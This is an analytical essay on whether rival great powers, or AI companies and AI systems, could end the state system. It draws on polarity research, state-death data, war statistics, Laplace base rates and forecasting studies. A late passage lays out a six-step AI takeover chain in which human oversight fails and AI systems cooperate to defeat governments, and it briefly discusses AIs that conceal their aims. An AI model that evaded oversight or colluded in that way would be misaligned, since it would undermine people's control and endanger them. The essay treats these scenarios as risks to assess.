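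The 59 per cent figure exaggerates the effect of polarity. Eleven of the 13 years at war followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a different president might have responded to them differently. The Soviet Union's long periods without an interstate war also lower the bipolar average. Taken by itself, the United States was at war for about 30 per cent of the bipolar years, in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973. Its share of time at war still roughly doubled after the Cold War, which is a serious problem for the claim that unipolarity is peaceful.

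### What the statistical tests found

Most tests of this question use the Correlates of War data, which begin in 1816. Wayman's 1984 article *Bipolarity and War* showed that earlier scholars had used "bipolar" both for power concentrated in two states and for alliances hardened into two blocs. During the Second World War, for example, there were two hostile blocs but several strong states. Wayman's measures of the two had a correlation of only 0.01 between 1815 and 1965, meaning they were almost unrelated.

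Wayman measured the major powers' capabilities about every five years and compared each measurement with the wars of the next five. He counted power as bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. Power was multipolar for 34 per cent of the period, and 27 per cent of the major powers' wars between states began in those years, slightly fewer than chance would suggest. Three quarters of these wars were large, including both world wars, while three quarters of those that began under bipolar power were small. This supports Waltz on the size of wars, though not on their number.

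The results for alliances were less consistent. Less war followed when blocs loosened in the twentieth century, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but more war followed in the nineteenth. Wayman suggested that rising hostility might have caused both the wars and the looser blocs, as governments left their alliances to keep their options open.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had found the opposite for the twentieth century, with more war following when there were more blocs, and so more pairs of blocs. But he counted blocs among all states, not only the major powers. In 1960 his list included a bloc of Finland and Mongolia, which raised the total from ten to eleven and the number of pairs from 45 to 55. His formula gave that bloc the same weight as NATO. The 1950s were the most bipolar decade since Napoleon by Wayman's measure, but among the four most multipolar by Bueno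 de Mesquita's.

Later studies did not settle the matter. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman (1988), in *Empirical Support for Systemic and Dyadic Explanations of International Conflict*, examined European crises from 1816 to 1965 and found that neither the distribution of power nor the number or tightness of poles affected the risk of war. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that wars were more frequent when power was moderately concentrated than when it was more even or more concentrated. Studies that looked for a straight-line relationship could easily have missed this pattern.

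*A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* (2009), a University of Alabama dissertation, applied several scholars' definitions of polarity within one research design and accounted for other influences on peace, such as democracy and trade. It ranked unipolar systems as the most peaceful and multipolar ones as the least. Thompson (1986), in *Polarity, the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare*, compared Waltz's theory, which favors two powers, with George Modelski's account of successive world leaders, which favors one. In both theories, multipolarity is the least stable arrangement.

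All these tests rely on very few cases. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman had complete data for 140 years, but wars between major powers began in only six of them, too few for one of their models to produce an estimate. The Cold War is the only modern worldwide case of two superpowers, even if it is divided into 44 yearly observations, and the years since are the only case of a single superpower.

Each case also coincided with other changes. The United States first used nuclear weapons in 1945, just as the bipolar period began, so nobody can tell from that period alone whether bipolarity or nuclear weapons kept the peace. The later unipolar period also had nuclear weapons, along with more democracies and more trade. Mueller, in *“Pax Americana” Is a Myth*, credits a general aversion to international war with keeping order, rather than American power or activity.

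Studying earlier periods can help separate the effects of polarity from those of nuclear weapons. Hopf (1991) studied Europe between 1495 and 1559, when the system had both multipolar and bipolar periods, and found that it was equally unstable in both. He attributed the instability to the balance between attack and defence, including how easily a conqueror could use captured resources to conquer more. This additional case does not refute Waltz, but it is a good reason for scenario studies to vary that balance as well as the number of leading powers.

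### When one power overtakes another

Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, argues that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the leading state. This contradicts the idea that an equal balance keeps the peace. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler studied the strongest powers since 1860 and found that major wars occurred only when one contender was overtaking another, and then only about half the time. Critics ask why the two sides would not foresee a long and ruinous war and avoid it. They argue that big wars usually become big because other states join in, which the original rivals may not have expected.

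The political scientist Graham Allison popularized a version of the idea as the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Athens' rise and Sparta's fear of it. His 2017 book *Destined for War* lists 16 cases over five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

Historians and political scientists have challenged both the choice of cases and the explanation of the wars. Allison's list includes Japan and the United States in the 1940s, but Japan's economy was about a fifth the size of America's and was not about to overtake it. In 1914 German leaders were at least as worried about Russia's growth as British leaders were about Germany's, so it is unclear which state was rising and which was afraid. Historians also pay less attention to rising powers that caused no crisis, so a list of this kind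 may leave some out and overstate the share of cases that ended in war.

Even if the list is right, 12 out of 16 is a rough guide. If the cases were independent and typical, the true rate could be anywhere from just under 50 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Twelve of the 14 cases before 1945 ended in war, but the two later ones, the American–Soviet rivalry and the rise of a reunited Germany in Europe, did not. Nuclear weapons may have prevented war in the first and European integration in the second, but two cases are too few to establish either explanation. The list supports concern about war between the United States and China, but it does not show that the chance is 75 per cent.

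### Three meanings of stability

Stability can mean that the great powers do not fight one another, that their number stays the same, or that states remain the system's main units. Deutsch and Singer combined these meanings, defining a stable system as one that keeps its essential characteristics and in which no nation becomes dominant, most members survive, and there is no large-scale war. Monteiro, who avoids the word "stability" altogether, notes that Waltz first defined it as both durability and peace, later dropped peace, and in 1993 admitted that he had confused the two.

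The ranking depends on which meaning of stability is used. The Cold War did very well if stability means the absence of war between great powers. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, says there has arguably been no such war since 1945, though anyone who counts China as a great power in 1950 will disagree, because American and Chinese troops fought in Korea. If stability means that the number of great powers lasts, the Cold War did poorly, because its bipolar system lasted less than half a century, while Europe's multipolar system lasted from at least 1816 to 1945, through two world wars.

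Almost all the statistical tests measure war. The state system survived in every period they cover, so they cannot show which number of great powers best protects it. The claim that bipolar systems are more stable therefore rests mainly on evidence about war, and does not show that two AI superpowers would preserve sovereign states.

Deutsch and Singer thought that tight bipolar systems were more dangerous than multipolar ones, but that even multipolar systems would destroy themselves in the long run. Ancient China's multipolar system did end in conquest. Deutsch and Singer hoped that a move from two powers to several would give humanity time to find a more dependable basis for order, provided that nuclear weapons did not spread too quickly. Waltz observed in 2000 that large changes in weapons and polarity had not transformed the international system, but he added that if something did transform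 it, the past would no longer be a guide to the future.

### If powers can rise within months

The older theories assume that power shifts over years or decades. A state that fears a rival has time to recruit soldiers, build factories or find allies, and the rival can watch it do so. If research by AI let a country or company gain a lead of several years in a few months, some of these responses would come too late.

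Waltz's case for two powers would be much weaker, because two governments that watch each other closely can still misjudge the balance of power if last month's information is already out of date. Wohlforth's case for one power would also be weaker, because the difficulty of challenging a leader deters rivals only while catching up is slow and expensive. A dominant position may not last long if a rival is four months behind and its technology is good enough. A leader that used its four-month lead to gain lasting control would avoid this problem, but the conditions that all these theories assume would no longer hold.

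Speed also makes promises harder to trust. Suppose two states divide income worth 100 a year. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning everything in a war now but only 20 per cent next year, and war costs each side 10 a year. By fighting now, the declining state can expect 40 a year. If it waits, the rising state will concede at most 30 a year, because the rising state could expect 70 from fighting. The rising state could promise more, but would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Even if the rising state handed over all 100 this year, a declining state that looked more than seven years ahead would prefer to fight.

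The danger comes from the speed of the change. If the same decline took thirty years, the chance of winning would fall by only one percentage point a year. The declining state could still threaten to fight next year, so the rising state would have to keep offering it an acceptable share.

How much each side expects to lose in a war matters just as much. If each expected to lose the equivalent of 60 a year, as it well might in a nuclear war, neither would gain by fighting however fast the balance changed. They would again be tempted to act if they could stop the rival with smaller losses to themselves. Covert sabotage of a data centre would bring far smaller losses than a nuclear exchange, at least if it did not lead to one. A very fast shift between nuclear powers might therefore produce a good deal of sabotage without open war.

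### If a pole is a company or an AI

Realist theory does not strictly require its actors to be states. Poulshock's mathematical version defines an agent as any individual or group that acts in concert, which could include companies and AI systems. Its agents prefer five rivals with one unit of power each to a single rival with five. But the model deliberately leaves out institutions, technology, geography and deception, and its simulations give every agent full knowledge of the others' power and relationships. These simplifications matter a great deal when the agent is a company subject to a government's laws or an AI that conceals its aims.

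Monteiro's test is more practical. In a system with a single great power, he counts another state as a "major power" if it has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war against any other state. North Korea passes because it has nuclear weapons. No AI company passes, however high its market value, because police could occupy its offices and the government could cut off its electricity. Anthropic obeyed the export order of June 2026, as one would expect of an organisation that cannot defend itself by force.

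Adding companies to a count of powers can therefore mislead. The United States, China and three American AI companies would make five actors and ten pairs, but the companies are not independent of Washington as France was of Russia in 1900. They cannot freely change sides, so they could not form the shifting alliances that Deutsch and Singer thought would calm a multipolar world. If a company became strong enough to refuse its government's orders, the first conflict would probably be inside the United States, and theories about relations between great powers would do little to explain it.

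AI systems would be even harder to count. A million copies of one model might act as a single power if they shared goals and coordinated, or as many powers if they did not. The divided attention that comes with having many rivals would also protect people less. A cabinet can follow only a few rivals closely, but an AI with enough computing power could assign a separate copy to watch each one just as closely. Governments that used such systems could do the same, so even in a world with many powers, every pair might be intense rivals.

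## How often states and state systems have ended, and how well experts have forecast it

Research on polarity mostly counts wars, but a state can fight many wars without disappearing. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted the disappearances. About half of the countries on an 1816 world map no longer exist.

### How states die

*The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Annexation clearly qualifies, but occupation can too. The American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq count, although the United States did not want either country's territory. Somalia after 1991 would not count, because no other government took control of its foreign policy.

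Fazal also had to decide which countries counted as states. The usual list, from the Correlates of War project, includes a country before 1920 only if Britain and France both had formal diplomatic missions there, which excludes much of Asia and Africa. She added countries that had signed treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France, as she explains in *State Membership in the International System*.

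Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, or about 43 in all. About a quarter of all states ended violently in that period. The world had about a third as many states then as it has now, so a typical state had roughly a 0.5 per cent chance of disappearing in any one year, or about 22 per cent over fifty years.

After 1945, very few states ended through violence. If violence had continued to end states at the pre-1945 rate while their number rose to nearly 200, about 50 would have ended this way by now. The clearest case since 1945 is South Vietnam, which North Vietnam conquered in 1975. A few other states ended by agreement, as East Germany did when it joined West Germany in 1990.

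In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival, but buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were much more likely to die. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer, and neither can convincingly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided all of Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795. Poland returned in 1918, and about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 also came back.

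These deaths changed the membership of the state system without ending it, because the territory usually went to another state. India is a partial exception, because British conquest had ended a whole regional system of states there by the middle of the nineteenth century. Fazal notes that Britain signed treaties with Indian states from Sindh to Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions in them, a slight that often came before an invasion. Older lists of states omit many like these. *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020), which uses a broader definition, identifies 482 sovereign states between 1816 and 2016.

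The death rate of individual states is little help in estimating the chance of a general collapse. If states died independently of one another, even at the pre-1945 rate, the chance that nearly all of today's states would die within fifty years would be practically zero. A general collapse would need a cause that struck most states together, and the worldwide record contains no example of one.

### Whether conquest has really ended

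Fazal attributes the change after 1945 mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the United Nations Charter and then had the power to enforce. She adds that nuclear weapons made great powers more cautious and that trade let countries get resources without seizing them. These changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much effect the norm had by itself.

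Later research complicates the explanation. Lemke's *How States Die* adds groups that controlled territory without outside recognition, and also finds no relationship between strength and survival. According to a review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), death rates after 1945 seem to have fallen more for these groups than for sovereign states. This is odd if the norm works by protecting recognised members of the United Nations, though the reviewer still thinks the findings fit a society of rules better than they fit realism. In *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, Goettlich (2025) questions the dating of the norm and looks for restraint about conquest among the imperial powers of the nineteenth century.

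Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the most serious challenge to the norm against taking territory since the Second World War. Fazal pointed out that a puppet government in Kyiv would have left the norm formally intact, although by her own definition Ukraine might have died as a state. If Russia annexed only Crimea and the east and other governments accepted it, Ukraine would survive but the norm would be weaker. Three years later she was more pessimistic, describing the norm as "now crumbling" in the opening of her essay, reprinted as RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025). That year President Trump talked about annexing Canada and Greenland.

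Most borders would probably survive a weaker norm against conquest. About four in five pairs of neighbouring countries have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago, and disputes rarely begin after such a long peace. A return of conquest would be terrible for states such as Ukraine, but conquest was common before 1945 and the state system survived.

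### The long peace and chance

Many scholars think large wars have also become less likely since 1945. Clauset published a test of this idea in 2018, using 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, and restated it in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). A new war started every 1.9 years on average, and the timing looks random, with a constant chance of a new war each year.

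The sizes of wars follow a power law, a pattern in which most cases are small and a few are enormous. Clauset illustrates this with height. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, most people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past a long line of them might see only small people for hours and wrongly conclude that giants had died out.

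Clauset defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths. A quarter of the 95 wars in his data were that large. There were 19 between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To simulate other histories, he kept the starting dates of all 95 wars and gave each one a size drawn at random from the historical record. In 62 per cent of these simulations, there was a period of peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one, so the long peace is quite compatible with chance.

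The peace is also compatible with a real change in the risk of war. Clauset estimates that it would have to last about another hundred years before the usual statistical tests could detect such a change, partly because there are so few large wars to count. His test does rule out a dramatic fall in the risk. A reviewer of Bear Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* for ISSF, an international security forum, reports a similar conclusion, that wars between states have become neither more nor less frequent since 1816.

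Clauset's test uses the total number of wars in the world. There are now about three times as many states, and about nine times as many pairs of states, so the same number of wars means less danger for a typical state. Clauset prefers not to adjust for this because pairs of countries do not go to war independently, but anyone studying the survival of states has a reason to make the adjustment.

If the pattern of wars has not changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43 per cent in any hundred years and about 25 per cent in any fifty. The Second World War did not end the state system. If Clauset's curve continued beyond that war, the largest on record, a war with ten times as many battle deaths would happen about once in 550 years, a chance of 8 or 9 per cent in any fifty. Nobody knows whether the curve does continue, or how many states would still function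 after such a war.

### A base rate for the state system

The state system has never collapsed, so the base rate of collapse has to be estimated from how long the system has lasted. The usual method is a rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If there has been no collapse in n years, the chance of one in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). Counting from 1815, when the Napoleonic Wars ended, there have been 211 years without a collapse, so the chance of one in the next fifty years is 50/262, or about 19 per cent. Counting from 1648 gives 378 years and a chance of about 12 per cent.

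The figures are less reliable than they look. Laplace's rule starts from a prior, an assumption about the risk made before looking at the record. Here the assumption is that every yearly chance of collapse between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. Without any evidence, the rule therefore gives a 98 per cent chance of collapse within the first fifty years, which hardly anyone in 1648 would have accepted. Centuries without a collapse have greatly lowered the estimate, but much of the remaining risk still comes from the prior.

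The table shows the chance of a collapse in the next fifty years under three priors. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on yearly chances close to 0 or 100 per cent. The last column assumes an average chance of one in a thousand a year before any evidence.

| Count starts in | Quiet years | Laplace | Jeffreys | One in a thousand a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1648 | 378 | 12% | 6% | 3.5% |
| 1815 | 211 | 19% | 10% | 4.0% |
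| 1945 | 81 | 38% | 21% | 4.4% |

Changing the prior can change the result more than eightfold. The start date matters a lot under Laplace's rule but very little in the last column. Each date is defensible, since textbooks usually date the system from 1648 but it became worldwide only after 1945. The figures for 1945 are higher because there are fewer years of evidence to set against the prior, not because the system has become more fragile.

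The state system's survival so far makes a constant collapse risk as high as 1 per cent a year hard to believe. At that rate, the system would have had only a 12 per cent chance of lasting from 1815 until now, and a 2 per cent chance of lasting from 1648. But its survival barely helps distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent, since a long period without collapse is likely under both. Over fifty years, the chance of collapse would be about 5 per cent at the higher rate and 0.5 per cent at the lower.

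Because the forecasts attribute collapse to a new technology, and some technologies matter far more than others, it may also be better to count technologies than years. One could count ten major military technologies since 1815: the machine gun, submarine, aeroplane, poison gas, tank, ballistic missile, nuclear weapon, spy satellite, guided weapon and cyberweapon. None of them ended the state system, so Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/12 chance of doing so, or about 8 per cent. If only nuclear weapons are comparable with advanced AI, the chance is 1/3. If one adds gunpowder to the ten and counts it as having ended the medieval order, the chance is 2/13, or about 15 per cent.

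None of these classes is obviously right, and which one people choose depends on what they think AI is. Someone who thinks AI is another weapon will choose the long list, while someone who thinks it could replace human decision-makers may reject the whole list, because no earlier weapon could do that.

### How well experts forecast world politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested expert political forecasts for about two decades and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probabilities of events, mostly one to five years ahead. Specialists in a country or subject had trouble beating both educated outsiders and simple rules that projected past rates of change.

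Tetlock found larger differences in accuracy between styles of thinking. "Hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, forecast less accurately than "foxes", who drew on several ideas and changed their minds more readily. The forecasters who expected nuclear weapons to abolish the territorial state argued rather like hedgehogs, though Herz was more like a fox in later revising his view. Tetlock's book did not show that experts do no better than chance, though it is often remembered that way.

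A few of Tetlock's questions looked 25 years ahead, so they could be scored only in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports better results than sceptics would expect. In 1988, 13 people judged which countries or groups would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and judged which countries would lose territory through secession or border changes.

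Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Over 25 years, 12 per cent of the countries that might have become nuclear powers did so, and 23 per cent of the border and secession questions ended in a change. The main measure was the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25.

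| Average Brier score over 25 years | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always predict the base rate | Always predict no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders and secession | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The forecasters were more accurate than the base-rate forecasts, even though those used the true rate of change, which nobody could have known beforehand. On questions about nuclear weapons, specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the changes that happened and 9 per cent to those that didn't. Expertise made no difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, especially for forecasts 25 years ahead.

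The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The only new declared nuclear powers were India, Pakistan and North Korea, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The specialists also knew which governments already had weapons programmes. *Expert Political Judgment* and the long-range study used different questions, so the long-range study's better results do not show that forecasting gets easier over longer periods. Within that study, accuracy fell as the period grew longer. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* suggests that the good results came from both fairly easy questions and unusually able forecasters.

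The study's question about nuclear war is the closest to a question about collapse, since forecasters also had almost no history to draw on. In 1997 the specialists on average gave a 5 per cent chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 10 years and a 40 per cent chance within 100. These figures are consistent, since a 5 per cent chance in each of ten decades comes to about 40 per cent over the century. The other forecasters gave 13 per cent for 10 years, which by the same calculation implies about 75 per cent for 100, but they gave 42, consistent with how people often underestimate how fast a small risk accumulates.

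No such war happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than everyone else. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions because it penalizes a forecaster very heavily for calling a disaster nearly impossible just before it happens. Even with logarithmic scoring, one event isn't enough to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one.

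Forecasts of collapse and transformation have a worse record than these. None of Russell's three outcomes had happened by 2000, and the intelligence forecasts for 2030 have been more accurate about the direction of change than about its speed. Many older forecasts cannot be scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed such forecasts and found that they were often too imprecise to check.

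### Why a detailed collapse seems likely

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul to judge the chance of a diplomatic break between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group judged the chance that the two countries would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent and the second group's was 0.47 per cent, although the second scenario can't be more likely because it requires an invasion as well as a suspension.

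In a 1983 article on the conjunction fallacy, Tversky and Kahneman reported that forecasters rated a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations as more likely than a break in relations alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. Scenario studies give many reasons of this kind.

An AI takeover might need six steps: developers build AGI, governments come to depend on it, its goals conflict with theirs, human oversight fails, the AI systems cooperate with each other, and together they defeat every government that resists. If each step has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12 per cent. Readers who find each step fairly likely can easily miss how unlikely all six are together.

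The same arithmetic can also understate a danger, because multiplying cautious probabilities over enough steps makes almost any outcome look very unlikely. If the true chance of each of the six steps were 90 per cent, the chance of all six would be 53 per cent. Some steps may also be unnecessary. For example, an AI that could defeat governments alone would not need to cooperate with others.

The state system could also end in several ways, so the total chance of its ending can be substantial even if each way is unlikely. Suppose there are five independent routes, such as conquest by one state, a takeover by machines, the spread of AGI to armed groups, a gradual loss of human control and an enormous war. If each has a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

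The five routes are probably not independent, because most of them need very capable AI. If each has a 5 per cent chance, the total chance that at least one happens ranges from 5 per cent, if all five happen in exactly the same circumstances, to 25 per cent, if no two can happen together. A common cause need not reduce the total much. Suppose that every route requires superintelligence, and that the routes are independent once it exists. If superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance and each route then has a 10 per cent chance, the total is about 20 per cent. If superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance and each route then has a 50 per cent chance, the total is just under 10 per cent.

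### Probabilities for an event without precedent

Some people think it is a mistake to put a number on an event like this. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue in *Radical Uncertainty* that people often know too little about the future to give meaningful probabilities, and that false precision can lead to bad decisions. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* compares very long-range forecasts to opinion polls, because they measure what people believe and offer little guidance about what will happen. Forecasters also get no useful feedback, because nobody can find out afterwards whether the chance of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was high or tiny.

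Governments have to act on some view of the risk, even if they never write it down. A minister who spends nothing on preventing a disaster is acting as if it were very unlikely. "Plausible" may mean 5 per cent to one official and 50 per cent to another, so they can agree that a disaster is plausible without noticing that their estimates differ. Using numbers reveals the disagreement, though it doesn't settle it. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, to debate threats to humanity for four months. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The debate did not materially change either group's forecasts.

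A post on the forum LessWrong shows both the use and the weakness of explicit estimates. Its author thinks superintelligence is almost certain to arrive eventually, with about a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2031, and that the world will then settle into one of three outcomes. In the first, one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. In the second, no nation gains one this century. In the third, AI or war destroys humanity or permanently deprives it of power.

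The author puts the chance that the leading project will try for dominance at 2/3, and the chance that such an attempt avoids catastrophe at 1/4, so the chance of lasting dominance is 1/6, or about 17 per cent. The chance that the project will aim for a balance among several powers is 1/3, and the chance that this avoids catastrophe is 3/4, so the chance of a balance without catastrophe is 25 per cent. The remaining 58 per cent is the chance of catastrophe. The state system would end under either lasting dominance or catastrophe, so the implied chance of collapse is about 75 per cent.

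That is four to six times the figure from Laplace's rule. Almost all of the difference comes from four judgements that the author does not derive from any record, though readers can substitute their own. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence in the next fifty years, a one in three chance that the leader tries for dominance, and a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe whether or not the leader tries would get 20 per cent from the same method.

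The method counts every attempt at dominance that avoids catastrophe as a success, and changing its numbers would not fix this. In one of the post's stories, other nuclear powers discover a secret project and force the leader to share control, so the attempt fails and several powers remain. If nuclear deterrence is as hard to defeat as Fearon thinks, such failures could be common, and the chance of lasting dominance would be lower than 17 per cent even if the author's other judgements were right.
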